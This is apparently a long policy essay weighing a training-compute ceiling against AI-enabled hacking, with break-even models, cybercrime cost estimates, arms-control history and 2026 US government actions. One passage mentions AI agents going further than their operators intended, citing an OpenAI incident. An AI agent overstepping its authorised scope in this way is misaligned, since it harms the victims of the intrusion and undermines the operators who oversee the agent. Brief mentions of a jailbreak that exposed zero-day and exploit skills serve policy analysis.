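| No ceiling; repair is twice as fast as well | 71% |
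| A ceiling that only defenders obey | 52% |

Changing the invented starting values would change the percentages but not their order. A freeze helps if everyone obeys it and repair would otherwise stay slow. If better models speed up repair as much as searching, a freeze does not help by this measure. If only attackers get better models, defenders do worse than they would with no ceiling.

The calculation leaves out how published fixes help attackers, which makes fast installation even more important. It also assumes that people would search no faster under a ceiling, but they could keep spending more on existing models and building better scaffolds. The many reports in 2026 came from existing models, and outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of Anthropic's candidates. A ceiling would therefore give maintainers less relief than its supporters might hope.

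A freeze now would also leave defenders with models that can find complex flaws but seldom repair them properly. Better coding ability should improve patches too, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos Preview. Better scaffolds might provide some of that improvement without larger models, but the 1Password researchers found that the models still needed supervision by skilled engineers.

Defenders would also lose their head start. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for about six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to come close to it. During that time, most attackers had nothing as good. Under a ceiling near the frontier, open-weight developers could keep catching up through better training methods, while companies would have less room to build a stronger model and give it to defenders first.

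Criminals mostly use models that other people have trained, so a ceiling would limit their tools whether or not they meant to obey it. A state that secretly trained a larger model is a more serious worry, because it could search for flaws that no permitted model can find, and defenders might not learn of them until an attack. OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw shows how long a mistake can survive in carefully checked code. A freeze would leave in place any similar flaws that today's models cannot find. That would be dangerous if even one state failed to comply, though fairly safe otherwise.

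## What limiting AI coding ability would cost the economy

Under a ceiling on training compute, the economy would lose the coding ability that larger models would have added. That loss is much smaller than the value of all AI coding, as long as programmers can keep the models they already use. Programmers with AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software, so the next improvement could be worth a little or a lot. Estimates of how much AI adds to cybercrime are even less reliable. If a ceiling is judged only on its cyber benefits, whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how many attacks it would prevent.

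### The value above the ceiling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI coding is worth $100 billion a year now and that larger models would raise this to $150 billion next year. If models were frozen at today's level, companies would still learn to use them better and build better scaffolds for them, so the value might reach $120 billion. The freeze would then cost $30 billion that year. Counting the full $150 billion as the loss would overstate it fivefold.

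A ceiling that also forbade people to use today's models would cost far more. If the models still allowed were worth $60 billion a year, the loss would be $90 billion. The cost of MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall between these cases, starting near that of a freeze and then growing. Programmers could keep today's models, but those would slowly go out of date as programming languages and tools changed, and equally good replacements would be years away.

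### What programmers produce with AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single employer, tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise.

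AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes trends that affected the whole company, but some of those trends may have come from AI. They therefore estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. They regard the company as close to a best case because it paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The estimated increase in older projects was only 12%, which is not statistically significant.

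The steady rate of reversals offers limited reassurance, because reversals count only the mistakes that somebody notices fairly soon, and human review declined. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone:

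| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

180% more commits led to only 30% more releases. The study also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry, and some of the extra code may not have shipped yet.

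Results were worse in METR's randomized trial of older tools, where developers who used AI took 19% longer to do their work but believed they had been 20% faster (Quartz, 2026). METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered this evidence unreliable. Although the trial is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, it gives good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

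### Why more code adds so little finished software

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and release it, and faster code-writing does not speed up those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, that gives

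Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, A is the code AI supplies and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of AI code would raise output by only 26%, because H stays at 1. Doubling both A and H would double output.

Forbidding larger models would cost the economy little if they only wrote more code, but much more if they could also take over reviewing and testing, or if people had to check their work less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review had already risen from about 19% to 84%. Review is a bottleneck at Anthropic too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working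 week to read everything their agents produced. A more reliable model would be valuable to such a company, so the modest rise in releases so far may understate what a ceiling on training compute would cost.

The two studies also differ on whether new models matter. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous ones, and that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, though output kept rising as developers used AI more. That null result is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the method cannot detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. But each generation of tools also brought better software around the model, which a training ceiling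 would not restrict. Some of the improvement would therefore continue under a freeze, though neither study shows how much.

### Revenue and use

AI companies' sales give a rough idea of the scale. Anthropic's revenue from all uses of its models, not only coding, rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

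The latest figure for a coding product is much older, from February 2026, when Claude Code had a run-rate above $2.5 billion, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). A run-rate projects current sales over a year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's total run-rate that month was $14 billion, according to *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (Axios, 2026), so Claude Code made up about 18%. If that share had stayed the same, Claude Code would have brought in about $3 billion in the third quarter. This estimate leaves out other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

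Usage data suggest a larger share. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Applying 35% to third-quarter revenue gives about $6 billion, but conversation counts are a poor proxy for revenue, since one long programming job can cost more than hundreds of short questions. Coding work was also moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's developer API. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total run rate reached $40 billion in August, but notes that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way.

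Revenue also differs from value. Customers presumably gain more from a coding agent than they pay for it, and a price cut lowers revenue without making the agent less useful. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports the company's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But revenue can overstate value too, because AI uses resources that could be used elsewhere. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. And most of today's revenue comes from models that a freeze would leave in use.

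Programmers' pay is probably a better base for an estimate. US companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programming labour (IT:U, *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*), so even a few per cent more output is worth billions. AI has also spread quickly through this work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a program trained to recognise AI-assisted code in more than 30 million contributions to public projects, and found that the AI-assisted share of US code rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025 (summarised in Complexity Science Hub, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*). By April 2026, the company in the pull-request study was labelling about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

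Counting only coding understates the cost of a compute ceiling, because the same training run also improves a model's other skills. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030, with scenarios ranging from business as usual to about twice the normal growth rate, and some far higher. If normal growth is 2%, doubling it would add about $600 billion in the first year to a $30 trillion economy. Anthropic sells AI, and these are scenarios rather than forecasts, but even a small chance of the higher-growth ones would outweigh most estimates based on coding alone.

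### What cybercrime costs and what AI adds

The best-documented figure for cybercrime losses is a poor estimate of what a limit on hacking skill might prevent. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024. About $6.6 billion of this was investment fraud, most of which a limit would not prevent because it depends on deceiving people rather than breaking into computers. The total also misses much of the damage from ransomware, which a limit might reduce. Reported ransomware losses were only about $12 million, because many victims never tell the FBI and the figure leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs.

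Broader estimates try to include unreported and indirect losses. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That estimate is a decade old and relied partly on falls in companies' share prices after attacks. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm, forecast worldwide costs of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by assuming that an earlier estimate would grow by 15% a year. That figure is hard to believe because it would be close to a tenth of world output.

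No one has a reliable estimate of how much AI adds to cybercrime losses. Police records seldom show whether a criminal used AI, and even when they do, someone has to guess what the criminal would have done without it. The documented cases are small compared with total cybercrime losses. If all 17 possible victims in Anthropic's 2025 data-extortion case had paid the largest sum demanded, they would have paid $8.5 million in total. But investigators find only some attacks, and that figure leaves out the harm to people whose records were stolen.

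*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company, in its share prospectus, estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. This figure is not a measure of criminal use, because the policies forbid many things besides hacking, and the amount customers pay for a model is a poor guide to the damage they do with it.

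### A break-even calculation

On cyber grounds alone, a ceiling pays if

(1 − s) × L − D > V

L is the extra loss per year that attacks would cause if developers built larger models. The share s is the part of that loss that would happen despite the ceiling, because attackers could use existing models, better scaffolds or more people. D is the loss that defenders would have prevented with the larger models, and V is the coding value forgone. Rearranging gives the extra losses needed for the ceiling to break even:

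L = (V + D) / (1 − s)

The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose US programming labour costs $400 billion a year and each 1% of extra output is worth 1% of that. Suppose also that defenders would lose $5 billion a year. The cells show how large L would have to be:

| Attacks that would happen anyway (s) | Larger models add 1% to programming output | 5% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18 billion | $50 billion | $130 billion |
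| 80% | $45 billion | $125 billion | $325 billion |
| 95% | $180 billion | $500 billion | $1,300 billion |

Even the smallest number exceeds all the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024, and the middle one exceeds the top of the White House range for all malicious cyber activity in 2016. L counts only losses that larger models would add, so ordinary crime would have to grow enormously to justify a ceiling, unless most of these inputs are far too pessimistic.

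The result depends most on the share s. Raising s from 50% to 95% multiplies the break-even point by ten, while raising the coding gain from 1% to 15% multiplies it by about seven. For a ceiling near today's frontier, s is probably high, because the attacks Anthropic has reported used models that such a ceiling would allow, and open-weight models are not far behind. If s is above 95%, the ceiling would cost more than it saves under any believable estimate of ordinary cybercrime.

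A ceiling that also withdrew existing models would raise V and lower s, the share of attacks that would happen anyway. If today's tools add 30% to output, as the figure for releases might suggest, V would rise by $120 billion, to $140 billion in the middle column. With D still at $5 billion and s down to 20%, the ceiling would break even at about $181 billion, compared with $500 billion for a freeze with s at 95%. But s would probably not fall that far, because criminals would keep their copies of open-weight models.

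### A small chance of a catastrophe

The best economic case for a ceiling comes from rare attacks on power grids, water or payment systems. The expected yearly loss from such an attack is its yearly probability multiplied by its cost. If larger models raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by one percentage point, that would add $10 billion to L.

No cyberattack has ever caused $10 trillion in damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. In a 2015 scenario, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that an attack on generators in the north-eastern United States could cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

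Take the middle row and column of the break-even table, and suppose that ordinary crime accounts for only $25 billion of the extra losses. A ceiling that stops a fifth of those losses saves $5 billion, which leaves $20 billion to find from catastrophes. The next table shows how much larger models would have to raise the yearly chance of one:

| Cost of the attack | If a ceiling would stop 1 in 5 such attacks | If it would stop 4 in 5 |
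|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 40 percentage points | 10 points |
| $1 trillion | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| $10 trillion | 1 point | 0.25 points |

A rise in probability of a quarter of a percentage point is easy to imagine but impossible to measure. A very small probability is therefore enough to justify the ceiling for someone who believes that a $10 trillion attack is possible and that a ceiling would usually prevent it, while someone who thinks the worst realistic case is a few hundred billion dollars would need an implausibly large one.

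A ceiling might stop a larger share of catastrophic attacks than of ordinary ones, because attacking well-defended targets probably takes skill that today's models lack. However, states are the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe, and they could train a model in secret. Some infrastructure also runs on old equipment that today's models may already be able to attack.

Developers would not bear the full cost of such an attack either. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance. A company that pays for only part of the damage has too little reason to avoid it, which is a good argument for some public control over dangerous models. But that argument supports mandatory testing or insurance as much as it supports a compute ceiling.

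### What better algorithms would give back

Better training methods would restore both the coding ability and the hacking skill lost to a ceiling. Supporters can therefore argue that the economic cost would be temporary. At the rates of progress used earlier, developers held to a third of the compute they wanted would catch up within about a year. But if both abilities recovered together, the security benefit would end when the coding loss did, and a ceiling that failed the break-even test would still fail it.

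Under a ceiling on training compute, developers could restore dangerous cyber capability by adding security training, even while better coding models remained unavailable. The ceiling would then keep costing the economy money after much of its security benefit had gone.

A delay could also have lasting benefits if people used it to fix vulnerable systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a one-year delay costs $20 billion in coding value and prevents $10 billion in damage from attacks, after subtracting the lost defensive benefits. The delay would then cost more than it saves. If utilities also spent that year replacing vulnerable equipment that would otherwise have suffered $5 billion in attack damage in each of the next three years, the benefit would rise to $25 billion and exceed the cost of the delay, not counting the cost of the new equipment. The extra $15 billion counts only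 if the utilities would not have replaced the equipment as quickly without the delay.

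## Why states may refuse to limit a militarily useful skill

A ceiling on training compute needs the agreement of governments, many of which employ hackers. A state that signed would limit its own spies and armed forces along with everyone else's. States have given up useful weapons before, but no treaty has yet made them give up hacking tools. In 2026, the US government mostly tried to keep AI hacking skill away from other countries while keeping it at home. States have strong reasons to refuse, but these apply more to some states than to others, and more to a ban on the skill than to a limit on very large training runs.

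### What hacking gives a state

Governments can rely on offensive cyber capabilities most for espionage. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues explain in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026) that a spy needs to succeed only once and can usually wait for an opportunity, as in the 2015 theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management. A military attack has to produce a predictable effect at a set time, and commanders usually need to be able to repeat it.

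Sabotage short of war can also succeed despite delays. Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, did not have to destroy any particular centrifuge on any particular day. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, which let them damage the programme without bombing it.

States also break into networks to prepare for a conflict. In 2024, US agencies said Chinese state hackers had hidden inside the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, in some cases for at least five years, so they could disrupt services in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

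Hacking has achieved much less in open war. Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela, and cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but in both cases the attacker was far stronger and soldiers decided the outcome. Russia's opening cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022, against a more evenly matched opponent, had limited effect, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. States might therefore lose little on the battlefield by giving up the skill, but few governments would willingly forgo a reliable source of intelligence.

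Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to raise the military value too. They attribute the weak record to a shortage of human labour, because analysts can study only so many targets and operators need time to replace an exploit after using it. They propose comparing how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim repairs it. If attackers disable the control systems of ten power stations a day and engineers restore eight, sixty stations are out of action after 30 days, even though each repair is quick. If AI helps the engineers restore ten a day, the damage stops accumulating.

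No war has tested this argument, and two of the paper's five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI. But a defence ministry that finds the argument merely plausible will be reluctant to agree to limit the skill.

### Why secrecy gets in the way of a trade

Arms negotiations often begin with each side declaring what weapons it has. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but an exploit may stop working, because the other side can fix the flaw as soon as it learns of it. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signaling paradox: a state that reveals a cyber weapon to deter an enemy also helps the enemy neutralise it. A negotiator who offered to give up twenty zero-days would have to describe them to prove they existed, and doing so would leave nothing to trade.

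A state can declare an AI model more easily than an exploit. OpenAI announced that Astra could find zero-days, and the announcement did not make the model less capable. A state could likewise admit to owning such a model and lose little. But if the other side wants proof of what the model can do, a realistic test might expose software flaws that the owner is saving for later. A limit on training compute largely avoids this problem, since inspectors need to know only how many operations a developer used in training.

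Even with good information, a state has to decide whether the trade is worth making. Let G be the value of the hacking skill it would give up, and H the harm that other people's skill of the same kind would do to it. Let x be the share of H that comes from criminals and states outside the agreement, and q the chance that the other members cheat without getting caught. Signing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × (1 − x) × H > G

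Suppose H is 100 and x is 30%, both invented values. A state with a G of 40 should sign if the chance of cheating is below about 43%. If G is 60, the chance has to be below about 14%. If G is above 70, even perfect inspection would not make the treaty worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the other members will restrain themselves only if this state does. If they would do so anyway, it would do best to stay out.

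### What earlier agreements limited

Most international agreements on hacking restrict how people use their tools rather than the tools themselves. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed that December. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and should report vulnerabilities responsibly. States should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but they are not expected to give up their own.

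In December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by norms that include not damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. That same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms give governments an agreed standard to cite when they condemn such an attack, and UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. But no inspector checks compliance, and a state that breaks the norms faces no automatic penalty.

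Presidents Obama and Xi made a narrower deal in 2015, agreeing that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies over the following year, though the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 the US government was again accusing China of stealing trade secrets.

Attempts to restrict the tools themselves have been less successful. In 2011, China, Russia and two other states proposed a code under which governments would promise not to spread "information weapons". Western governments rejected it, partly because they feared it would justify censorship.

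About forty states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013, they agreed to require licences for exporting systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", meaning roughly programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. They were mainly concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But security researchers complained that the wording also covered the exploits and technical details they sent abroad to get flaws fixed. After an outcry over its draft rule in 2015, the US government reopened negotiations, and in 2017 members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

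The controls had some effect. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team. However, the controls do not stop a government from building or keeping such tools, and China does not belong to the arrangement. Such rules can also be hard to draft. The members needed four years to separate attackers' tools from defenders' work, even in a fairly narrow category of software.

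An older American attempt to control software failed more completely. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export. Researchers and open-source programmers spread knowledge of encryption anyway, and companies lobbied against the rules, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable, and often no level of inspection does both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that agreement is hardest when inspectors can't tell military from civilian versions of a technology, and when both the armed forces and the economy depend on it. Hacking software fits both conditions well.

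Woodward and Rogoyski also discuss Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its skills. If two states gave up the same tool, one could therefore lose much more than the other, which makes an equal reduction hard to define.

A compute ceiling would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can recognise a very large training run by its size, whatever its purpose. But limiting such runs would cost the economy far more than limiting ordinary hacking tools.

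### What inspectors could count

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. On that basis, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge how well states could check one another's compliance with several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
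| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One scheme for data centres would combine special monitoring hardware with a jointly checked facility that could analyse sensitive information without exposing it. The proposal assumes difficult conditions, including developers who spread training across many small sites and militaries that use AI for secret work. The result is encouraging for a compute ceiling in general, but less so for one meant to limit hacking, because hacking skill does not always require a large training run.

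An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 8,000 chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. In the three-month case, the chips alone would draw over 20 megawatts, so the site might be detectable from satellite images and its electricity supply. A run of 10^24 operations would need only 80 chips for a year, which would fit in one room. Retraining the small security model described earlier would take sixteen chips about 21 hours.

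A state could also use a permitted model in private. An intelligence agency that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own machines breaks no training limit. To prevent such use, other governments would have to learn what the agency's computers were doing. Harack and colleagues propose ways to monitor this without revealing secrets, but they acknowledge that the conflict between transparency and security is the central political difficulty for some agreements.

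The better states are at hacking, the less they can trust monitoring devices in each other's data centres. A data centre's owner might hack a device to conceal a training run, and the inspector might hack it to steal secrets.

Within a few years, governments could probably verify a limit on large training runs, but they would have much less chance of verifying that nobody had gained the hacking skill the limit was meant to prevent.

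### How the US government acted in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order required it to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a jailbreak that exposed the models' ability to find zero-days and write exploits reportedly prompted the order. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

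The government relaxed the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised of the two models, which was otherwise limited to approved American institutions. International customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The June order did not require Anthropic to delete either model or stop training new ones, and Americans could in principle have kept using both. The government was trying to keep the skill from others without giving it up itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model, and argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The release of Kimi K3 the following month supports their argument.

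CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the order also hurt people who were using the models for defence. Rozenshtein's main criticism, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. This lack of a framework would worry treaty partners as much as customers.

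In January 2025, the Biden administration had already used a compute threshold for the same purpose. It put the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. The policy would have let American companies train models of any size while restricting who else could have them, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Judging by Anthropic's later disclosure, the threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

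In the other intervention, which the New York Times reported in December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect US government networks, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

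Axios published a similar account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, though it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

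If the reports are right, this request came closer than the June order to limiting a skill itself. It concerned one narrow line of research and applied regardless of model size. A training ceiling might not have covered the work. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough compute, and much of that compute would probably go to running models rather than training them. But research could have continued under the supervision of an agency that breaks codes, so the United States would not necessarily have given anything up. The agency also had a defensive reason to ask, because a delay gives organisations time to replace weak encryption.

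VandeHei adds that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This is evidence that a government will restrain its own developers. But secret restraint does little to build an agreement, because other countries cannot see it and respond.

The defence contractor Booz Allen tested American and Chinese models and had similar concerns, but its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to create and keep "cyber overmatch", a lead over its adversaries, by mastering AI agents for both attack and defence. The company would presumably profit from the spending this required. A treaty would be compatible with the report's more modest proposals, such as binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure, but not with overmatch, because two rivals can't both have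 the lead.

### Reasons to agree anyway

Rivals have a common interest in avoiding some attacks. The International Monetary Fund warned in 2024 that the worst cyber losses had grown fourfold since 2017, and that an attack on a bank could destabilise the wider financial system. Banks lend to one another and process payments across borders, so a government that crippled a major foreign bank might damage its own economy. The argument is weaker for power grids, since the United States and China do not share one. Each could still accept a limit on attacking the other's grid in order to protect its own.

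Governments also have reason to fear losing control of what they build. In 2017, hackers published an exploit stolen from the NSA, and within months the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used it. Western governments blamed North Korea for the first attack and Russia for the second. A stolen model could be worse because it could keep producing new exploits. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the cryptography work. Fear of theft gives the US and China a reason to slow down, though they could also guard their laboratories better.

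Escalation is another danger because a victim often can't tell whether an intruder has come to collect information or to prepare an attack. AI agents may also go further than their operators intended, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. If such an agent broke into a foreign electricity company during a crisis, the victim's government might have little time to work out what the intrusion meant.

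The United States and China have begun to discuss such incidents. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and an emergency communication channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

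Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Like most earlier cyber agreements, this agreement concerns conduct. Bessent also spoke of "major military actions", which would leave out most espionage.

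Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal for a compute ceiling as another attempt to hold them back. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently and that Chinese participants focus on existing practical issues, such as chip restrictions and content rules.

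Yet China might benefit from a ceiling near today's frontier. Its developers could keep catching up through better methods, while American companies could not use their larger supply of chips to train bigger models. The United States would therefore have the stronger reason to refuse, though its lead may be worth less than its officials suppose. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were only four to seven months behind at hacking, so the United States would have to keep renewing its lead even if it refused a ceiling.

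Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* argues that both countries should welcome talks as a way out of an escalating contest. An incident channel is probably the more useful near-term result of such talks, because it directly addresses the risk of misunderstanding and both sides can use it without giving up any capability.

### Countries with no frontier developer

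Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Most other states could agree to a ceiling without cancelling any training of their own, so their G in the earlier inequality is small. They still have reason to hesitate because their companies and cyber defenders use models made elsewhere.

Governments that rely on foreign AI models learned from the June order how quickly they could lose access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers began looking for other suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries that depend on foreign models may turn to Chinese AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite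 navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

Open-weight models protect these countries from such a cut-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could also restrict future releases. A ceiling well below today's frontier would make both problems worse. The United States and China would keep their existing models, but no other country could legally train an equal one until methods improved. Smaller states might see this as permanently dividing countries with the technology from those without it.

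States might find a ceiling of 10^26 operations more acceptable. At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars per 10^24 operations, the largest permitted run would cost around $100 million, which many governments could afford. The ceiling would stop the richest developers from using training runs too large for these governments to match, although a country would still need skilled researchers and money for experiments.

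States with capable hackers but no frontier developer, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, would have even less to lose. They could support a limit on American and Chinese training while continuing to use open-weight models. Countries that host data centres matter more for enforcement, because if one stayed outside the agreement, developers could rent chips there to train models that would be illegal at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single point of control, and suggests combining compute thresholds with limits on who can run powerful models.

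### An exemption for military programmes

Governments could make a ceiling easier to accept by exempting their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Nuclear safeguards have a narrower exception that lets a state withdraw material from ordinary inspection to fuel a submarine's reactor, provided the state does not use the material to make weapons.

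With a full exemption, a state could train models of any size for its hackers while its companies and citizens obeyed the limit. Private defenders would then face foreign agencies with better models, much like the earlier case in which only defenders obey a ceiling. A government could also pay a commercial laboratory to do the training, which would make it hard to keep the results out of civilian products.

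Negotiators could instead allow each state a fixed number of exempt chips in declared facilities. Inspectors would count the chips without seeing what they were used for. The allowance would have to be small, or a state could use the exempt chips for a training run above the limit. At the speed assumed above, 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year, and 24,000 could match Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Only 80 could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 in the same time. A large military will want far more than 80 chips for ordinary work such as analysing satellite images, so an exemption large enough for that work would also let it exceed a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

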